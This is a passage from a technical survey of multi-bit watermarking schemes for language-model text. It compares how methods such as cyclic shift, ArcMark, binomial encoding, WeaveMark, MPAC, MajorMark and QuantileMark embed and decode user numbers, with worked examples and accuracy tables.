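The default settings are W = 4 and f = 3, so about one window in eight can end a frame. The maximum frame length is 1.5 times the number of positions, or 18 tokens for 12 positions. Within a frame, no position can be more than one token ahead of another. We calculate that if every frame ran to 18 tokens, the number of tokens per position would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 over 300 tokens, compared with 4.8 for independent draws.

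After an edit, the decoder's count is wrong only until it reaches a four-token window that ended a frame during generation. That window still gives the same hash, so the decoder resets its count where the encoder did. Jiang and colleagues state that the damage extends over at most the maximum frame length plus the window length, which is 22 tokens for 12 positions.

That limit seems too low, because the text does not determine every frame boundary. If a frame ended at its maximum length, an inserted token moves the boundary, and the next frame also starts out of step. We calculate that about 45% of frames in a 12-position message would end this way if the minimum frame length equalled the number of positions. The decoder would still recover, but sometimes only after several frames. Even a 22-token loss is larger than the five tokens that one insertion affects in MPAC with a four-token context,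 so the balance in CABS comes with more damage per edit.

Jiang and colleagues chose the defaults by varying one setting at a time, with 24-bit messages in 300 tokens. In unedited text, the default combination reached a bit accuracy of 98.5%, while every alternative fell between 93.9% and 95.7%. Changing the window from four tokens to five lowered accuracy by four percentage points, which is odd because the window in unedited text mainly affects which tokens end a frame and has little effect on how evenly CABS distributes tokens. Some other difference between the runs may explain the defaults' higher accuracy, so a designer should not expect to gain three or four points by copying these settings.

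### When balancing helps

To isolate the scheduler's effect, Jiang and colleagues tested three schedulers (MPAC's random draw, the frequency table of Qu and colleagues, and CABS), each with two ways of embedding a symbol. One was MPAC's vocabulary lists, and the other was MirrorMark, which transforms the sampler's random numbers. The messages had 12 four-valued symbols, and the contexts were one or four tokens long.

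CABS distributed the tokens almost evenly, and clearly more evenly than the other two schedulers. It substantially improved MirrorMark with both samplers tested, but MPAC's detection rates stayed about the same and its bit accuracy rose only slightly.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods test for a watermark. Suppose one of four positions gets 85 of 100 tokens and the others get five each. MirrorMark's detection score adds up the evidence from all positions, so the three with few tokens contribute mostly noise. MPAC counts only the votes for the winning value at each position, and positions with few tokens hardly affect the total. This may explain the detection rates, but not MPAC's small gain in bit accuracy, since MPAC also has to decode the positions with few tokens.

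The strength of the evidence per token may be the better explanation. In our table of symbol errors, a position with three tokens fails about eight times as often as one with nine if every step offers free choice, but less than twice as often if half the steps offer none. Most remaining errors occur at starved positions when each token is strong evidence, so balancing removes many of them, but errors occur everywhere when the evidence is weak. This would also reconcile the ablation with the diagnosis of Qu and colleagues, who blamed MPAC's errors on starved positions after testing it with short contexts and, by default, a bias of δ = 6. With a bias that strong, almost any token at a position can identify the symbol, so a missing token matters much more.

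For the provider with 22 positions, the choice of scheduler therefore depends on how much information each token carries. With a mild bias and ordinary prose, independent draws leave at least one position with three tokens or fewer in only about 1% of answers, as long as the context is long enough to avoid frequent repeats. Most misread symbols will then come from positions with a reasonable number of tokens, so a shorter message or a longer answer will help more than a better scheduler.

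## Putting several parts of the message, or all of it, in every token

Under position allocation, each token is evidence for only one symbol. When many tokens are suitable, this leaves some of the choice among them unused, because the encoder favors all tokens on the right list equally. A watermark can use more of that choice by making each token depend on several symbols or on the whole message, but this can make decoding much slower.

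### A separate signal for each message

The simplest approach treats every message as a different yes-or-no watermark. *Towards Codable Watermarking for Injecting Multi-bits Information to LLMs* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic version that hashes the message together with the recent tokens. Different messages then have unrelated green lists, so the decoder must count the green tokens for all 2^b possible b-bit messages and pick the message with the most.

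Trying every message is slow, but it lets every token contribute to a single decision. For a wrong message, the green lists are effectively random, so its score behaves like that of unwatermarked text. We calculate that the highest-scoring wrong message should reach a z-score of about 2.7 for 8-bit messages, 4.2 for 16 bits and 6.2 for 32 bits. In the experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues with 200 tokens and δ = 2, watermarked texts had an average z-score of 8.4. A typical such text therefore contains enough evidence to pick out one 32-bit message from 4.3 billion, if the decoder has time to try them all.

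*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster way to try the messages. At each step, the encoder generates one list of random numbers and shifts it by m places for message m, moving the numbers that fall off one end to the other. The first token in the vocabulary gets the first number under message 0, the second number under message 1, and so on. These numbers decide which tokens the watermark favours.

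The decoder generates the list only once per token and shifts it according to which token appears in the text, so that the first entry is the score for message 0, the second the score for message 1, and so on. It adds these lists over the whole text and picks the message with the best total. This avoids generating a new list for every message, but the decoder must still add up one score per message.

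A list has only as many distinct shifts as it has entries, so a list as long as the vocabulary limits messages to about 15 bits for LLaMA-2 and 17 for Llama 3.1. Longer lists remove this limit but slow down generation. When Yoo and colleagues lengthened the message from 16 to 24 bits, the time to generate one text rose from 14 to 50 seconds.

Fernandez and colleagues tested user identification with 1,000 simulated users and 100 texts from each, averaging 149 tokens. They allowed one false positive in a million unwatermarked texts. With a green list and δ = 3, they identified the right user for 69% of texts with 10 possible users and 55% with 10,000. Accuracy falls because each additional user gives unwatermarked text another chance to match by luck, so the threshold must be stricter. If each user's score passes by chance with probability p, at least one of M users' scores passes with probability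 1 − (1 − p)^M. With 10,000 users, p must therefore be about one in 10 billion. This strict threshold also kept the detector from identifying the wrong user in any of these tests.

### Where whole-message signals still win

Cyclic shift works very well for short messages. Gloaguen and colleagues tested 8-bit messages in answers of 250 to 350 tokens, using each method's best setting that kept perplexity at or below 4. Cyclic shift recovered 98.3% of the messages, slightly more than their own method at 97.0%. It was also the best method at 16 bits, and decoding a 350-token text took only 8 milliseconds.

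Yoo and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, finding that MPAC had higher bit accuracy than cyclic shift and message hashing for messages longer than 8 bits, even in unedited text. But bit accuracy underrates methods that recover either the whole message or a random one, since a random message still has half its bits right on average. In a 16-bit test by Gloaguen and colleagues, cyclic shift recovered 77.8% of messages. If the other 22.2% were random, bit accuracy would be 77.8% + 11.1% = 88.9%, which is what they measured. BiMark, which uses position allocation, had a similar bit accuracy of 84.8% but recovered only 11.4% of the messages.

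The same calculation applies to MPAC's bit accuracy of 95.1% for 16-bit messages. With that bit accuracy, an all-or-nothing method would recover about 90% of the messages intact, while a method with independent bit errors would recover about 45%. A provider that needs the complete user number could therefore prefer cyclic shift even where MPAC has the higher bit accuracy.

Trying every message is also more practical if the message is only a user number. The provider in our example has 10 million accounts and can skip the unused numbers. Scoring all accounts on a 300-token text takes 3 billion additions, which is acceptable for investigating one complaint but not for scanning the web. Including the day in the message multiplies the work by 3,650. As a compromise for longer messages, Yoo and colleagues suggest dividing the message into blocks, using position allocation to choose a block at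 each step, and encoding the whole block by cyclic shift. Four blocks of 11 bits would hold our 44-bit message, and the decoder would try only 2,048 values for each block.

### ArcMark's points on a circle

ArcMark, from Gilani and colleagues, also tries every message when decoding, but it replaces the hash with a random linear code. At each step the encoder does the following:

1. It uses the context hash to generate one random number per message bit, each between 0 and p − 1.
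2. It adds up the numbers for the bits that are 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by p. For the message 101, random numbers 5, 2 and 6, and p = 8, the sum is 11 and the remainder is 3.
3. It converts the remainder to a point on a circle, here 3/8 of the way round, and rotates this point by a random amount that the decoder can also compute.
4. It places all tokens around the circle in random order and favours tokens near the rotated point.

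Flipping any bit changes the sum unless that bit's random number is 0, so nearly every token depends on the entire message. The message 000 always has a sum of 0, but the random rotation spreads its points around the circle just like those of other messages, so it doesn't favour particular tokens.

The last step must favour nearby tokens without changing the base distribution on average, which is an optimal-transport problem. We can imagine 64 equal heaps of sand at the 64 possible rotated points, and a hole for each token whose size is proportional to the token's base probability. The encoder works out how to fill all the holes while moving the sand as short a distance as possible. It then draws a token at random, giving each token a probability equal to the share of the actual rotation's heap that went into its hole. A token with a base probability of 75% receives 75% of all the sand, so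 it comes up 75% of the time over all rotations.

To decode, the program finds each token's place on the circle and undoes the rotation. For every possible message, it adds up the distances between these places and the points that message would have produced. A wrong message is off by 90 degrees per token on average, while the right one should be closer. Gilani and colleagues prove that a version of ArcMark reaches the capacity of about 0.279 bits per token in their simple model with two equally likely tokens. The proof applies to very long texts and does not cover the uneven token probabilities of real models.

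The exhaustive search limits the length of the message, though there is some disagreement about the limit. Gloaguen and colleagues left ArcMark out of their 32-bit tests because decoding would take too long, yet Gilani and colleagues report results for 32-bit messages on 500 texts. By our calculation, decoding each of these 300-token texts requires computing about 1.3 trillion distances, which is feasible on powerful hardware but takes a lot of computation.

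Gilani and colleagues found that ArcMark recovered many more long messages than BiMark, but they did not test cyclic shift. In the 16-bit test above, ArcMark recovered 41.7% of messages, compared with 77.8% for cyclic shift. Gloaguen and colleagues had to write their own version of ArcMark, so their implementation could account for some of the difference.

### Every bit in every token

Binomial encoding, introduced by Gloaguen and colleagues, also makes every token depend on the whole message, but the decoder can read each bit separately. For an m-bit message, the encoder does the following at each step:

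1. It seeds the generator with the context hash, usually from the last three tokens.
2. It gives every token in the vocabulary m random scores, G¹ to Gᵐ, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
3. It compares these scores with the message. If bit i of the message is 1, it keeps Gⁱ, and if the bit is 0, it replaces Gⁱ with 1 − Gⁱ. The result is 1 exactly when the token's score matches the message bit.
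4. It adds up the m results to get the number of matches, which is between 0 and m.
5. It favours tokens with more matches.

The number of matches follows a binomial distribution, which gives the method its name. In the simplest version, the last step works like a green list, where the encoder adds δ to a token's logit for every match, so the new probability is proportional to p0 × e^(δ × matches).

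As an example of our own, take the message 101, four candidate tokens and δ = 1.

| Token | Base probability | Random scores | Matches with 101 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 40% | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 15% |
| fast | 30% | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 30% |
| rapid | 20% | 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 54% |
| swift | 10% | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1% |

"Rapid" matches the whole message and becomes the most likely choice. If the model picks "fast" instead, the token still supports the first two bits and counts against only the third.

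The decoder needs only the text and the key. It regenerates each token's m random scores and treats them as votes, so "fast" gives the votes 1, 0 and 0. For each bit, it takes the majority over all tokens. Decoding a 32-bit message requires 32 counts instead of 4.3 billion comparisons, and the work grows in proportion to the message length. Each count also measures confidence in that bit.

The message affects the text at any single step. With the same random scores but the message 010, "quick" would have a probability of 49% and "swift" 34%, while "rapid" would fall to 3%. But these differences average out over random keys. Flipping the scores for the 0 bits leaves their distribution unchanged, just as a fair coin remains fair when we swap its sides. So no message is easier to embed or read than another on average over keys, provided that the decoder breaks ties at random, as Gloaguen and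 colleagues do. For one fixed key and one prompt, two users can still get texts of different quality.

### Why spreading the bits can help

In binomial encoding, every token gives a vote on every bit, but each vote is weak because a token rarely matches much more than half the bits of a long message. To see whether the extra votes make up for this weakness, we compared binomial encoding with position allocation for a 32-bit message in 320 tokens. We assumed that the model offers a fixed number of equally likely tokens at each step and that the encoder always takes one that matches best. The table gives the average lead of the correct value over the wrong one for each bit, in standard deviations of the vote.

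| Tokens to choose from | One bit per token | All 32 bits in every token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

When each token carries one bit, having more than about four tokens to choose from hardly helps, because one of them almost certainly has the right value. A larger choice keeps helping when every token carries all the bits, because it is more likely to include a token that matches unusually many of them. With only two tokens to choose from, the difference between the methods is small, but it still affects how often the whole message is recovered. If bit errors are independent, a lead of 1.6 standard deviations on each bit gives about a 15% chance of getting all 32 bits right, and a lead of 1.8 gives about 30%.

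In real models, tokens are not equally likely, and an encoder that always chose the best match would damage the text. Larger symbols would also let position allocation use more of the available choice among tokens. Still, judging by the calculation, binomial encoding should help most in text with high entropy and cannot help at steps with only one possible token.

### Helping the bits that are nearly tied

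The basic encoder gives every match equal weight, even if some bits are already safe and others are at risk of being misread. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore add a stateful encoder, which keeps track of the votes so far. For each bit i, let dᵢ be the number of tokens so far that match the message minus the number that don't. The decoder would currently read the bit correctly if dᵢ is positive.

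Suppose the text will have T tokens, t of which the model has already written. If all remaining tokens voted at random, the bit would end up correct with a probability of about

Φ(dᵢ / √(T − t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The remaining votes have an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(T − t), so the formula measures whether they are likely to overturn the present lead.

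The encoder then gives each candidate token u the score

score(u) = Σ Φ((dᵢ ± 1) / √T),

where the sum runs over all m bits, with + 1 if the token matches bit i and − 1 if it doesn't. This approximates the expected number of correct bits after choosing u. The encoder doesn't know how long the text will be, so it averages the score over T = 200, 300, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. In tests, this average came close to the best single value of T for each text length.

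The stateful encoder favours bits that are close to a tie, though Gloaguen and colleagues describe it less precisely as favouring bits that are not yet decoded correctly. A match on bit i raises the score by Φ((dᵢ + 1)/√T) − Φ((dᵢ − 1)/√T), which is largest at dᵢ = 0 and falls off equally on both sides. For T = 300, we calculate that a bit leading by 20 votes has about half the weight of a tied bit, and one leading by 40 has 7%. A bit trailing by 20 votes also has about half the weight, because it is less likely to be corrected. Since the watermark pushes all bits towards their correct values, the bits it has helped least will usually be near a tie rather than far behind.

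In our example, suppose the first two bits of 101 each lead by 30 votes and the third is tied. With T = 300, a match on either of the first two bits then counts 0.22 times as much as a match on the third. "Rapid" is still the best choice, but "quick", which matches only the third bit, now scores higher than "fast", which matches the first two.

The decoder only counts votes, so it stays the same. The stateful encoder also treats all messages alike on average over keys, because its weights depend on how many tokens match a bit, not on whether the bit is 0 or 1. However, it stops strengthening a bit once its lead in votes seems large enough. Compared with the basic encoder, it lets the decoder recover more whole messages but fewer bits with high statistical confidence.

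### A few coded bits per token

*WEAVEMARK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts several bits of the message in each token, but not all of them. It builds on BiMark, which changes the base distribution for each token in ten small adjustments, called layers. Each layer splits the vocabulary into two random halves and makes one half slightly more likely and the other slightly less. The message bit and a keyed coin toss together decide which half becomes more likely. Because the coin is fair, each half is as likely to gain probability as to lose it, whatever the message, so the adjustments cancel out on average.

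BiMark uses all ten layers at a step to embed the same bit, while WeaveMark divides them among up to ten different bits. Each bit then gets votes from more places in the text, which spreads the evidence more evenly. When Park and colleagues went from one bit per token to ten, the share of 16-bit messages recovered from 50 tokens rose from 3.0% to 25.6%.

However, the layers are not equally reliable, because the encoder applies them one after another and the earlier adjustments disturb the votes of the later layers. In a test with Llama-3-8B, the first layer's votes were correct 72.2% of the time and the tenth layer's only 57.0%. If the encoder always assigned the layers in the same order, some bits would get less reliable layers throughout the text, and messages that differ only in those bits would be easier to confuse. WeaveMark shuffles the layers at each step, using the context hash so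 that the decoder can repeat the shuffle. In one test with 32-bit messages in 200 tokens, this raised message accuracy from 24.9% to 54.3%.

WeaveMark embeds coded bits from an error-correcting code, which turns each 16-bit block of the message into 32 coded bits. A 32-bit message therefore becomes 64 coded bits across two blocks. For each coded bit, the decoder subtracts the votes for 0 from the votes for 1. It then tries all 65,536 valid codewords for each block and picks the one that agrees best with these margins. A result of 100 votes to 99 therefore counts for much less than 100 to 0, whereas an ordinary majority vote would treat them the same. The decoding work grows in proportion to the message length because longer messages need more blocks.

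Park and colleagues added the components one at a time, with 32-bit messages in 200 tokens.

| Method | Accuracy of embedded bits | Message accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BiMark | 93.2% | 20.8% |
| With several bits per token | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| With shuffled layers as well | 96.7% | 55.9% |
| With the error-correcting code as well (WeaveMark) | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| BiMark with only the error-correcting code | 79.8% | 80.6% |

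The code doubles the number of embedded bits, which lowers their accuracy, but it can correct most of the errors. Most of the improvement over BiMark comes from the code, since BiMark with the same code recovers 80.6% of messages. Spreading and shuffling add another 9 percentage points.

### Comparing binomial encoding with position allocation

Gloaguen and colleagues directly tested the effect of spreading by dividing a 32-bit message into 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 segments. At each step, the encoder used the context hash to choose one segment and applied binomial encoding to all its bits. With 32 segments this is position allocation with one bit per token, and with one segment it is full binomial encoding. All versions used the same rule for favouring tokens, so the test isolates the effect of the number of bits per token better than comparing different methods does.

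In the settings of practical interest, using fewer segments gave higher message accuracy at the same perplexity, though each further reduction helped less. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from putting several bits in each token, even if not all of them. The stateful encoder brought another large improvement, but this segmented version has no equivalent because the hash, rather than the vote count, determines which bits a token carries.

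They also compared binomial encoding with eight earlier methods. In their main experiments, the encoder picks the token with the highest score(u) + λ log p0(u) instead of using the simple bias δ. A larger λ gives more weight to the token's probability under the model. The keyed scores are the only source of randomness in this choice.

The table below gives each method's best message accuracy among versions that stayed within the perplexity limit. The results are for 32-bit messages in answers of 250 to 350 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B. Each row changes one setting of the main experiment, which used a temperature of 0.7. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more varied.

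| Changed setting | Perplexity without watermark | Perplexity limit | Binomial encoding, stateful | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 4.99 | 6 | 62.9% | 20.9% |
| Only the 25 likeliest tokens allowed, instead of 50 | 3.17 | 4 | 40.4% | 4.8% |
| Questions in Chinese | 6.55 | 8 | 37.4% | at most 0.2% |

These differences are large, but the perplexity limits allow some loss of quality. At temperature 1, the best earlier method was MC2Mark, which is distortion-free and so stays close to the original perplexity of 4.99, while binomial encoding could raise perplexity as far as 6. The comparison therefore shows what a provider can gain by accepting slightly worse text. The advantage is much smaller among methods that avoid distortion. RSBH (the method of Qu and colleagues) and MPAC catch up with binomial encoding when the provider accepts strong distortion.

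The result was similar when Gloaguen and colleagues measured quality by programming ability. Without a watermark, the model solved 46.3% of the tasks in HumanEval, a standard programming test. Among watermarks that kept this above 40%, stateful binomial encoding recovered 17.3% of 32-bit messages, compared with 6.0% for the best earlier method. At that rate, a provider would still misread about five out of six user numbers.

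The 89.8% for WeaveMark does not show that it is better than binomial encoding. Park and colleagues used news text, which may have offered more choice of tokens than answers at a temperature of 0.7. BiMark recovered 20.8% of 32-bit messages in Park and colleagues' 200-token tests, but only 0.2% in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, even though the texts were longer. Neither group tested the other's method. The two methods may work well together, since WeaveMark's error-correcting code could also be applied to binomial votes.

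The main form of binomial encoding is slower than MPAC. With 16-bit messages, generation took 8 times as long as it did without a watermark, or 11 times as long with the stateful encoder. A simpler version that fixes λ in advance reduced this to between 2 and 3 times, close to MPAC, with similar accuracy. Decoding took about 70 milliseconds per text.

### Why position allocation is never necessary

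Binomial encoding and position allocation are special cases of a general scheme in which the encoder multiplies each match by a weight and adds up the results. Basic binomial encoding gives every bit the same weight, the stateful encoder adjusts the weights as it goes, and position allocation sets all but one of the weights to zero. The best weights must be at least as good as those of position allocation, but they could in principle be the same ones.

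Gloaguen and colleagues therefore prove a broader result in an appendix. For any multi-bit watermark W, they construct another watermark V that produces text of exactly the same quality and is at least as easy to decode, but in which every bit influences every token that the model has some freedom to choose. Their proof changes only how the program draws the tokens:

1. At each step, W turns the base distribution into a watermarked distribution that depends on the message. It then draws a token from this distribution with a private random number, which the decoder never learns.
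2. V uses the same watermarked distributions, but it takes the random number from a secret table that the decoder also has. The table has a separate, independent number for every combination of step and possible message.
3. V looks up the number for the current step and the actual message, and uses it to draw the token from the watermarked distribution.

For any given message, the numbers in the table are as random as W's private ones, so V and W produce each text with the same probability, and the quality is the same by any measure. V's decoder can also ignore the table and do what W's decoder does, so the best decoder for V makes no more errors than the best one for W. This is true for any measure of error, including bit accuracy and message accuracy, and whether or not some messages are more common than others.

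Every bit influences every token. Flipping one bit gives a different message, so V looks up a different, independent number. If at least two tokens are possible, the new number has some chance of leading to a different token. Let q and q′ be the watermarked distributions before and after the flip. Two independent draws give the same token with probability Σ q(v)q′(v), which is at most the largest probability in q and therefore less than 1.

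A provider can thus replace any position-allocation scheme with one that uses every bit at every step, without losing quality or accuracy. But the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement, because V may do no better than W. To use the additional information, the decoder would have to check the table for every possible message, which we calculate is about 1.3 trillion numbers for a 32-bit message in 300 tokens. Any unfairness in text quality also remains, because each message keeps the same distribution of texts as before.

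Gloaguen and colleagues state that a strict advantage over position allocation remains unproved in general. The proof also does not cover binomial encoding, which gives up some of the information in the text so that the decoder can count each bit separately. The evidence for binomial encoding therefore comes from experiments, mainly the one with 1 to 32 segments.

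## Giving each symbol value its share of the probability

Once the encoder knows which symbol a step carries, it favours different tokens depending on the symbol's value, so the message can affect the text. Vocabulary lists and equal shares of the probability do this in very different ways. We can compare them at a single step that carries a two-bit symbol, which has four possible values. The step's four candidate tokens come from the example by Zhu and colleagues and have base probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05.

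### One vocabulary list per value

MPAC shuffles the vocabulary, cuts it into four lists and adds the bias δ to the list that matches the symbol. Suppose each of the four candidates lands in a different list. The lists contain equally many tokens, but their probability budgets are 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. If the favoured list has a budget of q, the chance that the model picks a token from it is

q e^δ / (1 + q(e^δ − 1)).

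We calculated the following table for δ = 2. The last column gives the average surprisal of the chosen token under the unwatermarked model, which determines the perplexity of the text.

| Favoured list contains | Chance of a token from that list | Chance of the 80% token | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80% token | 96.7% | 96.7% | 0.44 bits |
| The 10% token | 45.1% | 48.8% | 1.92 bits |
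| One of the 5% tokens | 28.0% | 60.6% | 1.82 bits |
| No watermark | – | 80% | 1.02 bits |

Embedding one of the values barely changes the text, because the model writes the token it would probably have written anyway. Embedding any of the other three makes unlikely tokens several times more common. With a bias of 2, the 80% token is still the most likely one in every row, so Zhu and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe these values as forcing the model to override its natural choice. The text does become more surprising on average.

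The symbol values that produce worse text are also harder to decode. When the symbol favours the 10% token, the decoder votes for the correct list 45.1% of the time and for the list with the 80% token 48.8% of the time. When the symbol favours a 5% token, it votes for the correct list 28.0% of the time and for the wrong list 60.6% of the time.

These errors partly cancel out because MPAC reshuffles the vocabulary for each new context. The 80% token falls in each value's list at about a quarter of such steps, so no user number keeps the advantage. Over many such steps, the correct list gets 49% of the votes and each wrong list gets 17%, so the decoder eventually finds the right value.

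The imbalance still wastes evidence, since equal budgets would give the correct list 71% of the votes. The example also assumes a favourable arrangement, with one candidate in each list. When the candidates fall into lists at random, we calculate that a given value's list contains none of the four about 32% of the time, and the correct list gets only 41% of the votes on average.

### Sharing out the likely tokens

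Several methods keep the vocabulary lists but try to give every value a reasonable token. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed Balance-Marking, which uses a second, proxy language model to estimate which tokens are likely, then assigns each message a set of tokens with enough probability. If one token is nearly certain, Balance-Marking makes it available to every message. This protects the text, but that step then carries no information about the message. *SSG* (2026) also balances the vocabulary split, using the model's logits, but for yes-or-no watermarks.

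*WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. It sorts the vocabulary from most to least likely and assigns the tokens to the values in turn. With four values, value 0 gets the tokens ranked 0, 4, 8 and so on, value 1 gets those ranked 1, 5, 9 and so on, and values 2 and 3 follow the same pattern. Each value therefore gets one of the four most likely tokens. Near-synonyms often have similar probabilities, so they tend to go to different values.

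However, assigning whole tokens can't divide an 80% token among four values, so in our example it produces the unequal budgets in the table above. WaterMod's published algorithm also never changes which value gets which ranks, so value 0 gets the most likely token at every step. This is worse for message symmetry than MPAC's random lists, which favor different values at different steps.

The effect is especially clear with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Park and colleagues tested WaterMod this way with δ = 2.5, which multiplies a favoured token's weight by 12.2. We can apply these settings to the example:

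- For value 0, the model writes the 80% token, which is correct.
- For value 1, the weight of the 10% token rises to 1.22, above 0.8, so the model writes that token, which is also correct.
- For values 2 and 3, the weight of the favoured 5% token rises only to 0.61. The model still writes the 80% token, and the decoder counts it as a vote for value 0.

A message of all zeros would therefore produce the same text as no watermark, and the decoder would read that message in any unwatermarked text the model wrote with greedy decoding. Using the key to relabel the values at each step would prevent zero from keeping this advantage throughout the text.

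In tests with 16-bit messages on the small model Qwen-2.5-1.5B, WaterMod preserved the model's abilities better than MPAC. The model solved 40.3% of a set of school maths problems with WaterMod and 31.8% with MPAC. On a set of programming tasks, it solved 26.2% with WaterMod and 20.6% with MPAC. The two methods had almost the same perplexity on news text. The comparison covers text quality and detection, but not how often the decoder recovered the message.

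### Favouring at least half the vocabulary

Another way to protect quality is to favour more tokens. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MajorMark, which cuts the shuffled vocabulary into one piece per message bit. It favours every piece whose bit matches the more common bit value in the message. For the message 110111, it favours five of the six pieces.

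The decoder counts the tokens in each piece and splits the pieces into a high-count group and a low-count group. Pieces in the high-count group have the majority bit. The encoder includes this bit in the context hash, so the decoder can determine whether it is 0 or 1 by trying both values and keeping the one that makes the counts more uneven. The wrong value scrambles the pieces and makes the counts nearly equal.

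Xu and colleagues tested 32-bit messages in 500 tokens with δ = 2. MajorMark had a bit accuracy of 96.7% and a perplexity of 4.43, compared with 89.2% and 5.03 for MPAC. Unwatermarked text had a perplexity of 3.81. MajorMark+, an improved version that divides the message into blocks, had a bit accuracy of 97.8% and a perplexity of 4.49.

But half the vocabulary may not hold half the probability. Suppose the message has four bits and each candidate in our example falls in a different piece, from most to least probable. The message 1100 then has a budget of 90%, while 0011 has 10%. A larger list is more likely to include the 80% token, but the budgets can still be just as unequal.

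MajorMark also creates a new asymmetry, because the number of favoured pieces depends on the message. If nearly all bits are the same, the encoder raises almost every token's logit by the same amount, which hardly changes the probabilities. Messages of all zeros or all ones would have no watermark, so Xu and colleagues exclude them. Using MajorMark+, they also compared 32-bit messages in which 23 bits had the majority value with messages in which 26 did. With δ = 2, bit accuracy was 85.6% for messages with 23 majority bits and 80.2% for those with 26. With δ = 6, the decoder recovered every bit of both, but perplexity was 5.90 with 23 majority bits and 4.91 with 26.

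Here the message itself affects both recovery and text quality. Reshuffling the vocabulary doesn't help, since the number of favoured pieces stays the same throughout the text. Such lopsided messages are rare. We calculate that about 2% of random 32-bit strings have 23 or more bits of the same value, but a provider with millions of users would still assign many of them.

The provider could avoid this by using only messages with equally many zeros and ones. There are about 601 million such 32-bit strings, so the restriction reduces the capacity by less than 3 bits and leaves more than enough messages for 10 million accounts. In a test with 100 balanced 64-bit messages, MajorMark still had a bit accuracy of 87.6%, compared with 82.6% for RSBH, the method of Qu and colleagues, at a similar perplexity.

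A later method from the same group favours every list except the symbol's own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) first tested this idea by itself in *XMARK*, with a decoder that picks the list with the fewest tokens. In our example with δ = 2, three of the four values would raise the 80% token's probability to between 84% and 88%. The value whose list contains that token would reduce it to 35%, so quality suffers for fewer values, but more severely.

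The evidence is also weaker. With 16-bit messages, the simple version had a bit accuracy of 91.4% after 500 tokens, compared with 95.1% for MPAC, and the gap was wider at 100 tokens, at 9.5 percentage points. XMark therefore shuffles the vocabulary several times at each step and favours only the tokens that lie outside the symbol's list in every shuffle. Each token then gives the decoder several observations instead of one.

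### Equal bins on the probability line

QuantileMark, which Zhu and colleagues published in April 2026, divides the probability itself instead of the vocabulary. A token can then belong partly to one value and partly to another. At each step, the encoder does the following:

1. It sorts the tokens from most to least likely and lays them out on the line from 0 to 1, where each token v has a stretch as long as its base probability p0(v).
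2. It cuts the line into M bins of equal length, where M is the number of symbol values.
3. It uses the key and the last few tokens to choose a message position and a random one-to-one assignment of symbol values to bins.
4. It looks up the bin for the current symbol and draws a random number u from that bin only.
5. It outputs the token whose stretch contains u.

In our example, the 80% token occupies the line from 0 to 0.8, the 10% token occupies 0.8 to 0.9, and the two 5% tokens fill the rest. By our calculation, the four bins give the following probabilities.

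| Bin | 80% token | 10% token | Each 5% token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | 20% |

To write this as a formula, let μ(v, r) be the length of the part of token v's stretch that lies in bin r. The bin has a length of 1/M, so a uniform draw from it lands on token v with probability

p(v | r) = μ(v, r) / (1/M) = M μ(v, r).

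The 80% token has a length of 0.05 in the last bin, so its probability there is 4 × 0.05 = 20%. Each value gets exactly 1/M of the probability, however uneven the base distribution is. A token's lengths across the bins add up to its base probability, so averaging over all bins gives back the base distribution, which makes the method message-unbiased. With MPAC's lists in our example, the same average would give the 80% token a probability of only 67%.

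The decoder runs the model over the text to rebuild the line and the bins. If all bins are equally likely beforehand, the probability that token v came from bin r is the share of its stretch that lies in that bin:

P(r | v) = μ(v, r) / p0(v).

For the 80% token, this is 0.25/0.8 = 31.25% for each of the first three bins and 0.05/0.8 = 6.25% for the last. Any other token must have come from the last bin. The decoder converts these probabilities into scores and adds them up for each message position.

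Unlike a vote in MPAC, this support can be spread over several values. The 80% token correctly favors none of the first three bins over the others.

### Unequal effects at a single step

The four values have equal budgets but affect this step differently. Three of them always produce the 80% token and leave no visible trace in the text. The fourth reduces that token's probability from 80% to 20%, a larger drop than any value causes with MPAC's lists. We calculate an average surprise of 0.32 bits for each of the first three values and 3.12 bits for the fourth. The average over all four is 1.02 bits, the same as without a watermark.

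QuantileMark's evidence is also unequal. The last bin disturbs the text most but is the easiest to recognise, because 80% of the time it produces a token that no other bin can produce. The other three bins always produce the token with 80% probability, so seeing that token doesn't reveal which of them was used. With vocabulary lists, by contrast, the values that disturb the text most are also the hardest to read.

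Sorting the tokens concentrates the disturbance in one bin. If the 10% token came first on the line, the first and last bins would each contain more than one token, and the 80% token would have a probability of at least 60% in every bin. The text would then vary less between symbol values, but by our calculation each token would reveal an average of only 0.44 bits about the symbol, compared with 0.54 when the tokens are sorted.

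If symbol value 3 always had the last bin, users with many 3s in their numbers would get stranger text than other users. The keyed relabelling in step 3 prevents this by giving each value a random bin whenever the context changes. With four bins, each value gets the last one a quarter of the time on average.

Relabelling also lets the decoder recover every value. At any step like our example, the correct value has a 25% chance of being assigned to the last bin and then an 80% chance of producing a token that identifies it, or 20% overall. Over 25 such steps, the chance that no token identifies the value is 0.8^25, or about 0.4%. Real text has many steps with less choice of token, and the decoder's probabilities are not exact, so actual error rates are higher.

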